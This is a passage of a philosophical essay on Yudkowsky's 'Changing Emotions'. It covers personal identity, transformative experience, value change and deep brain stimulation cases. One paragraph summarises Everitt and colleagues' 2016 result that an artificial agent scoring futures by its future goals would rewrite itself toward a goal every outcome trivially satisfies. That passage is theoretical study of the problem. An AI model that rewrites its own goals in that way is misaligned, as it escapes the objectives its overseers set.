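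Access to his memories would not be enough to make her the same person, though. Parfit imagines a woman called Jane who agrees to have a surgeon copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She seems to remember lightning striking a church tower in Venice, where she has never been, and seeing Paul's face in the mirror while shaving "her" beard. She learns what part of Paul's life was like from the inside, but she doesn't become Paul, because there are too few psychological links between them. Parfit also assumes that Jane's brain can play Paul's memories without any extra circuits. That is a fair assumption in a thought experiment, but Yudkowsky doubts it is true.

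### Whose pain it would be

Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) gives the best reason to think that the man would survive even the overnight change. In it, someone who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. He then adds that you will forget this warning, then that you will forget everything else, and finally that you will have a different character and false memories of another life. Williams thinks none of these additions would comfort you, and that you would fear the derangement as well as the torture.

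Yudkowsky's man faces a milder prospect, since he would keep at least some of his own memories. Suppose he learns that the woman who wakes up tomorrow will have a terrible toothache. If he dreads it as his own pain, he already believes that he will be there to feel it, whatever he would call her. On Parfit's physical criterion he would be right, because enough of his brain still exists and belongs to a living person. This criterion reverses Yudkowsky's verdicts, since the rewritten woman is the man if she has his neurons, and an upload is not him because it has none of them.

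Williams doesn't think every fear carries over in this way. Someone terrified of heights need not dread being on a mountain tomorrow if he will have lost the phobia by then. Pain is different because it hardly depends on character. So the man has reason to fear the toothache, but less reason to fear sleeping with men if the woman will want to. He may still hate the idea of coming to want it, and Williams allows that people can reasonably fear such changes in themselves.

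But Williams also has a story that supports the opposite answer. Two people, A and B, enter a machine, and each body comes out with the other person's memories and character. One body will then receive $100,000 and the other will suffer torture, and each person chooses beforehand, on selfish grounds, which body gets which. Whoever comes out with A's memories will complain or rejoice about A's choice, so it seems that A has moved to B's body and should have chosen accordingly. Williams admits that both stories convince him. (He also assumes that A and B are much alike, because a difference in sex might make it hard to recognize one person's character in the other's body. He sets aside the very case that Yudkowsky takes up.)

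Williams noticed that the two stories differ in point of view, and *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan 2021) is about that difference. When we watch the exchange from outside, we think the person goes with the memories and character, but when we imagine waiting for the torture ourselves, we think we stay with the body. Yudkowsky's remark that he wouldn't call the woman "me" describes her from outside. He might have been less sure if he had asked himself whether he would mind her toothache.

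Parfit replies to Williams by imagining a range of operations on himself. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells, and he survives, slightly more like Greta Garbo and with a new taste for acting. In the most drastic, they destroy his brain and body and build a copy of Garbo at thirty out of new matter, and the copy is plainly not him. Somewhere between them, it seems, replacing a few more cells must make the difference between life and death, and Parfit finds that incredible. He concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" is empty. Someone who knows how many cells and memories survive already knows everything that will happen, and can describe the same outcome as his survival or his death.

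Williams had already objected that a person can do nothing with the answer that there is no fact about whether he will survive. The man can fear pain or be glad to escape it, but he can't half-expect a toothache because it is undecidable whose it will be. Parfit grants that his view is very hard to believe about oneself. I have no such difficulty believing Yudkowsky's view that a plain rewrite "just kills you", but he hasn't justified his certainty. The woman produced by an overnight rewrite keeps the man's brain cells and perhaps most of his memories, so if Parfit is right, there may be no fact about whether he survived.

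### Deciding that it is still you

A reader called Simon objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if he believed in a soul that some changes preserve and others don't. Simon denied that there is any objective fact about whether tomorrow's person is you. He argued that people believe they are the same person after sleeping because they evolved to, and that someone who came to think sleep ends a person would not be mistaken. Where such intuitions are weak, he thought we should shape them to suit ourselves: "Just decide that it's still you." Davis asked in the same thread whether it would be cheating to define his identity so that the change could not disrupt it.

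Williams would say that lawyers can settle by convention who owns a piece of property after a bewildering series of transfers, because somebody has to own it, but that it doesn't help a man who fears tomorrow's pain to learn that other people have good reason to call the sufferer by another name. Parfit is closer to Simon, since he agrees that in the middle cases there is no hidden fact to get wrong. But he adds that if we draw the line ourselves, it is arbitrary and can't make the prospect on one side any better than the prospect on the other. If the man considering the change decides that the woman would still be him, she won't have any more of his memories as a result.

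Another reader thought Yudkowsky was asking for a permanence that nobody has. This reader wrote that adolescence, old age and strokes change a person massively, and that falling in love or reading a book does so a little. The reader was not even confident that the self writing the comment would outlast posting it, but thought that something always carries over and gives a pleasant sense of continuity. Yudkowsky could answer that adolescence takes years, so it is no precedent for a change in one night. A stroke is a better precedent, because it can alter someone's character within hours, and families usually keep visiting the patient as the same person, even while they grieve for how he used to be.

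Two readers whose hormones had changed reported different effects on their sense of identity. One had chosen castration, lived for a while without replacement hormones and later took some testosterone. He never felt that he had become a different person, and if anything grew more interested in transhumanism. The other began taking hormones without expecting much effect on personal identity. No single change was dramatic, but many subtle ones and a few moderate ones made this reader "almost a completely different person". The reader thought that going through them all at once would probably destroy a person's sanity.

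The two reports need not conflict, because the treatments were different and the second reader mentioned other difficulties in forming an identity. They may also be about different things. Parfit separates numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. When we say that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident, we mean that this one man has changed a great deal. The second reader seems to mean something similar, and writes "I" for the person both before and after the hormones. The second reader's experience is a real example of small changes adding up to a large one.

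## How to tell a good change of emotions from a bad one

Yudkowsky's larger interest is in emotions that no human has had, and he uses the change of sex from male to female to approach them. In *Changing Emotions* he calls this change close to a worst case for difficulty, because the target is fixed, nobody chose it for being easy to reach from a male brain, and the engineer has to make massive, coordinated changes to brain areas already in use. Adding one emotion to the existing set might be a lot easier. He also calls the change close to a best case in another respect, because female minds already work and human society has a place for them, with plenty of people to talk to. The first person to feel something between sexual love and the joy of thinking would have nobody to talk to who had felt it too.

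Yudkowsky considers emotions among the most dangerous things to change: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." A man will complain if an engineer damages his eyesight, but he may thank the engineer for damaging his values.

### Why later approval proves so little

Suppose an engineer offers a woman an operation that would give her a new emotion. Under her present values, staying as she is scores 10 and living with the emotion scores 4. Under the values she would have afterwards, the new life scores 9 and going back scores 3. She would refuse the operation today, and after having it she would refuse to reverse it. If someone forced it on her, she would later say she was glad. If someone then forced her back, she would say she was glad of that too. Her answers depend on which values she holds at the time, so they can't show that either change was good.

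The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a comic version of this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). You have one chance to become a vampire, a modern one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it and sincerely tell you it is the best thing ever, but everyone who recommends the change is already a vampire.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same flaw in a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forcing them. A nudge passes the test if people judge it legitimate afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains that a nudge that changes people's values can pass just because it changed those values.

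There are cases in ordinary life too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have produced a different child. Pettigrew still thinks she should wait.

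### What is prime and what is right

Yudkowsky is open to people changing their emotions. He asks whether anyone wants to still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold, and assumes that nobody does, though a reader replied in 2024, "I absolutely want to". But he says that people who replaced their emotions at random would end up wanting "what is prime, instead of what's right".

The phrase refers to Yudkowsky's August 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, in which a species cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They are sure that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. An ancient leader declared 91 correct, but over the following centuries educated people came to disagree. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. None of them can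 say what makes a heap correct, but a reader can work out that they like prime numbers, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. They also expect any very intelligent machine to agree with them, because they think a mind that approved of heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be a threat.

Yudkowsky thinks the Pebblesorters care about something other than what is right, rather than being mistaken about it. Greater intelligence would only make them better at finding large primes. A woman given random emotions would probably be in a similar position. She might feel about a heap of 13 pebbles as she once felt about a rescued child, and not notice that anything was missing.

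One reader thought the parable supported the relativists among the Pebblesorters, because if there is no reason to prefer primes to other numbers, there may be no reason to prefer our values to the Pebblesorters'. Even so, a person has to choose by some values, and the fact that another mind would choose differently gives her no reason to adopt its emotions.

Yudkowsky doesn't fully trust present values either, which makes the problem harder. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, he says that parts of today's world would horrify Benjamin Franklin because they have improved. One reader asked how we know they have improved, since Franklin might be horrified because they are horrifying. Another answered that basic values have hardly changed since the Enlightenment, and that moral progress mostly means dropping taboos that got in the way of those values. A third pointed out that the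 people who held those taboos probably counted them among their basic values.

The Pebblesorters' war suggests how to tell progress from mere change. The philosopher with the two heaps persuaded people by showing them something they could judge by their own standards. A surgeon who made them love heaps of 1,957 would have left them just as convinced but taught them nothing. So one test of a new emotion is whether you would approve of it by your present values if you knew more and had thought longer. Neither Franklin's first reaction nor the opinion of a Franklin with a rebuilt brain would settle that question.

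In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues showed mathematically that whether an artificial agent should rewrite its own goals depends on which goals it uses to judge the result. If the agent foresees how a rewrite would affect its later behaviour, and scores the resulting futures by its current goals, its best policy is to leave those goals effectively unchanged. If it scores each future by the goals it will have then, its best policy is to adopt a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly. In the example with the woman, the first agent compares 10 with 4 and refuses the change. The second compares 10 with 9 and also refuses, but it would accept any emotion that led to a score of 11.

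Unlike such agents, people often want to want different things. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to value seriousness slightly less. He could do this by spending more time with his friend Gail, whose balance he admires. Because his present values favour the change, it is about as clear an example of a good one as there is.

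### Rules of caution

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises authors and futurists to ask what changing the environment could achieve before altering minds, and then to prefer small changes to minds over big ones. For instance, if godlike machines would make people feel unnecessary, his rule favours keeping the machines out of people's affairs over altering people so that they don't mind. Where men's qualities and women's desires don't match, he suggests nudging the averages until people can solve the rest of the problem themselves.

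A reader objected that we cannot opt out of emotional change, because emotions are part of a larger system and humanity has already changed its surroundings a great deal while its emotions stayed fixed, with poor results. That seems too pessimistic about any single change, since someone who dislikes a new environment still has the old values to judge it by and can often leave. But the objection is more persuasive over a very long future, and Yudkowsky had already come close to making it in a post published the day after "Changing Emotions".

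Yudkowsky observed that we feel most strongly about the kinds of events that affected reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as falling in love or running from a tiger. A good future will have fewer dangers like tigers. People may also want to get rid of some emotions, and he gives racial prejudice as an example. Each time people remove an emotion, or the occasions for it, without replacing it, life becomes less involving. He therefore thought our descendants would need new emotions.

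Yudkowsky proposed starting with a life whose major events are worth caring about, then attaching emotions to those events in proportion to their long-term effects. His tentative example of such an event was creating a child. He rejected attaching pleasure to whatever happens often or is easy. That would make people happier, but by the same reasoning one might as well replace brains with pleasure centres. He used office work to illustrate the present mismatch between emotions and daily life, since people spend their days on something that arouses no passion. He thought the future should change either the work or the feeling.

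Yudkowsky ended "Changing Emotions" by asking what the criteria for a good change are, and this is the closest he comes to an answer. It rules out a lot, but somebody still has to make the hardest judgement, which lives are worth living, before choosing emotions to suit those lives.

A mistake in a small change does less harm than a mistake in a large one, but mistakes can accumulate over a series of small changes, and each slightly altered person may approve of the next alteration.

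### A trial with an enforced return

The reader who said we can't opt out suggested a compromise. You would take on a new emotional make-up for an hour, a year or even a century, with no way to cancel while you were in it. You would then return to your old one, with your memories as intact as possible, and decide whether to go back to the new one for good. You could spend centuries trying changes that other people recommended, rather than picking them at random. The reader admitted that you might still end up choosing a state you now consider wrong.

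The trial is especially useful because it separates learning from being altered. The woman in the example comes back with her old values, so she isn't approving of the new emotion only because she has it. If she had guessed the new life's value at 4 and now, by her old values, puts it at 12, she has a good reason to return to it. But she has to understand what she remembers, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can do so without the circuits that recorded the memory.

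Yudkowsky also asks what should happen if the man changed into a woman no longer wants to change back. His earlier self wished to return, but "why should that desire be binding on your present self?" After a week, there is a fairly strong case for honoring the earlier wish, because the man agreed to the trial on that condition. After a century, she would have friends and projects that the man never knew, and the return would feel like an instruction from a distant ancestor. A shorter trial is therefore easier to justify, although it teaches less.

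Paul's work explains why anyone would need a trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it changes your core preferences and you cannot know what it is like until you have had it. Becoming a parent is her main example. In standard decision theory, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul objects that if you don't know what an outcome will be like, you have no reliable value to assign it.

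Other philosophers think you can know the value of an experience without knowing what it would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems reasonable to look. Harman points out that you can learn something about being a parent by caring for a much younger sibling. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like, and so isn't choosing authentically.

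Paul's argument is stronger for new emotions than for parenthood. The first person to feel a new emotion has no reports to consult and perhaps no similar experience to draw on. Later users will have reports, but only from people who, like the vampires, have already been changed.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew spent over a decade struggling to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. To solve this problem, he treats a person as a corporation of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self evaluates an option by averaging the scores that all the selves would give the resulting life, weighting each score by how much that self deserves to count.

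Let *w* be the weight of the woman's present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her later self. If she stays as she is, both selves give that life 10, so the average is 10. If she changes, the average is 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which equals 9 − 5*w* and can't exceed 9, so she should stay. If her later self gave the new life 12 instead, the average would be 12 − 8*w*, and changing would be better only if her present self had less than a quarter of the weight.

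The calculation leaves out the 3 that she gave to going back under her new values. Pettigrew thinks "I'll be glad I did it" goes wrong because it compares that 3 with the 9, when both scores come from her altered self and that self would live only one of the two lives. The useful comparison is between how each life would seem to the selves who lived it.

His weights depend partly on how much the selves have in common, including their memories, beliefs and values. The approval of a drastically altered self therefore counts for less than that of a slightly altered one, which supports Yudkowsky's preference for small changes.

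Paul objects that this approach treats your future selves as though they were other people, and that it requires a common scale for the values of different selves. The second objection is especially serious for new emotions. An operation that made the woman delighted with everything might raise her score for any life to 100, and anyone following the formula would then choose the operation unless somebody corrected the scale. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but it is an open question whether any such method works.

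### Patients who preferred the change

Doctors already alter moods with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes and run a current through a chosen region. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, one patient of the neurologist Matthis Synofzik broke into a huge smile as the voltage rose and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety shot up. They settled on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he asked for more, because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and Nautilus quotes him as saying, "It's not my job as a neurologist to make people happy."

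The man still had his judgement, since he could tell that 5 volts was too much. But the device had already lifted his mood, and that mood led him to ask for more. His doctor could turn the voltage down and ask him again, an advantage that Yudkowsky's engineer would not have.

Another patient, who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, was very happy with her stimulation even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms. Stimulation can also make someone like something specific. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old who suddenly developed a distinct preference for Cash's music after doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit.

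Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists had turned the idea into an unchallenged narrative. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) replied that the concern was exaggerated but not baseless. In one review of 82 patients' charts, nine patients (11%) had developed an elevated mood from stimulation. The field also lacks randomized trials (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*), so it is hard to separate the effects of the current from those of the illness and other treatment.

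For Yudkowsky's purposes, it matters most whether patients notice changes in themselves. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives reported that the patients had become worse at thinking before they acted. *Becoming more oneself?* points out that the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this point. Relatives can be wrong too, but the disagreement suggests that a changed person shouldn't be the only judge of the change.

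In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a change of character may be part of the recovery rather than a side effect, according to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, because patients who are free of intrusive thoughts can act more as they want to. Like Giang, these patients wanted the change before they had it.

### Who could make the change

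All these tests require someone to predict what an altered person would feel and value. The day before he published "Changing Emotions", Yudkowsky described how a Friendly AI might do this. It would work out the pattern of a person's neurons, predict the effects of a change and judge them by that person's values. When it altered one part of the brain, it would also adjust the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. It would have to do all this without simulating the person in so much detail that the simulation was itself a new person.

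People altering themselves unaided would rely on trial and error. Some experiments would kill them, and earlier backups would take their place. They could test a change on a copy first, but some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. Their goals might also shift too gradually for them to notice, and they would then choose the next alteration based on the shifted goals.

Yudkowsky thought that building AI demanded extremely precise knowledge and that a badly made AI would probably kill everyone. He thought enhancement by trial and error had some chance of working without that knowledge, but that failures might produce insane gods who ruled over everybody else.

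Yudkowsky sums up the dilemma as "growing up is a grownup-level problem". People need mature judgement to choose the changes that would give them mature judgement. Building an AI doesn't avoid this, because its makers have to give it the right values while they are still ordinary humans. He calls this "the same core challenge either way".

One reader accused Yudkowsky of attacking human augmentation "to rationalize his working on from-scratch AI", and saw no quantifiable argument that AI was easier. The post's wording lends this some support, because it describes a "cleanly-designed" AI but humans who "plunge ahead". But Yudkowsky had conceded that both routes were hard. Another reader added that AI might be worth choosing even if it was no easier, because it could bring greater benefits. A third pointed out that people can become more capable by working with external machines, without altering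 their brains.

In 2009, Yudkowsky presented AI as the likelier guide to altering human minds, but he has since changed his preferred route. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, and suggest augmenting human intelligence so that people become better able to work out how to make such an AI safe. This doesn't contradict his warning about emotions, because a more intelligent person could keep the usual human ones. But his old argument that the brain's parts depend on each other applies to intelligence too, so he now recommends something whose risks he once stressed. The reader accused him of attacking this approach to protect his AI work. His support for it now makes the accusation less convincing, though it can't show what his motives were in 2009.
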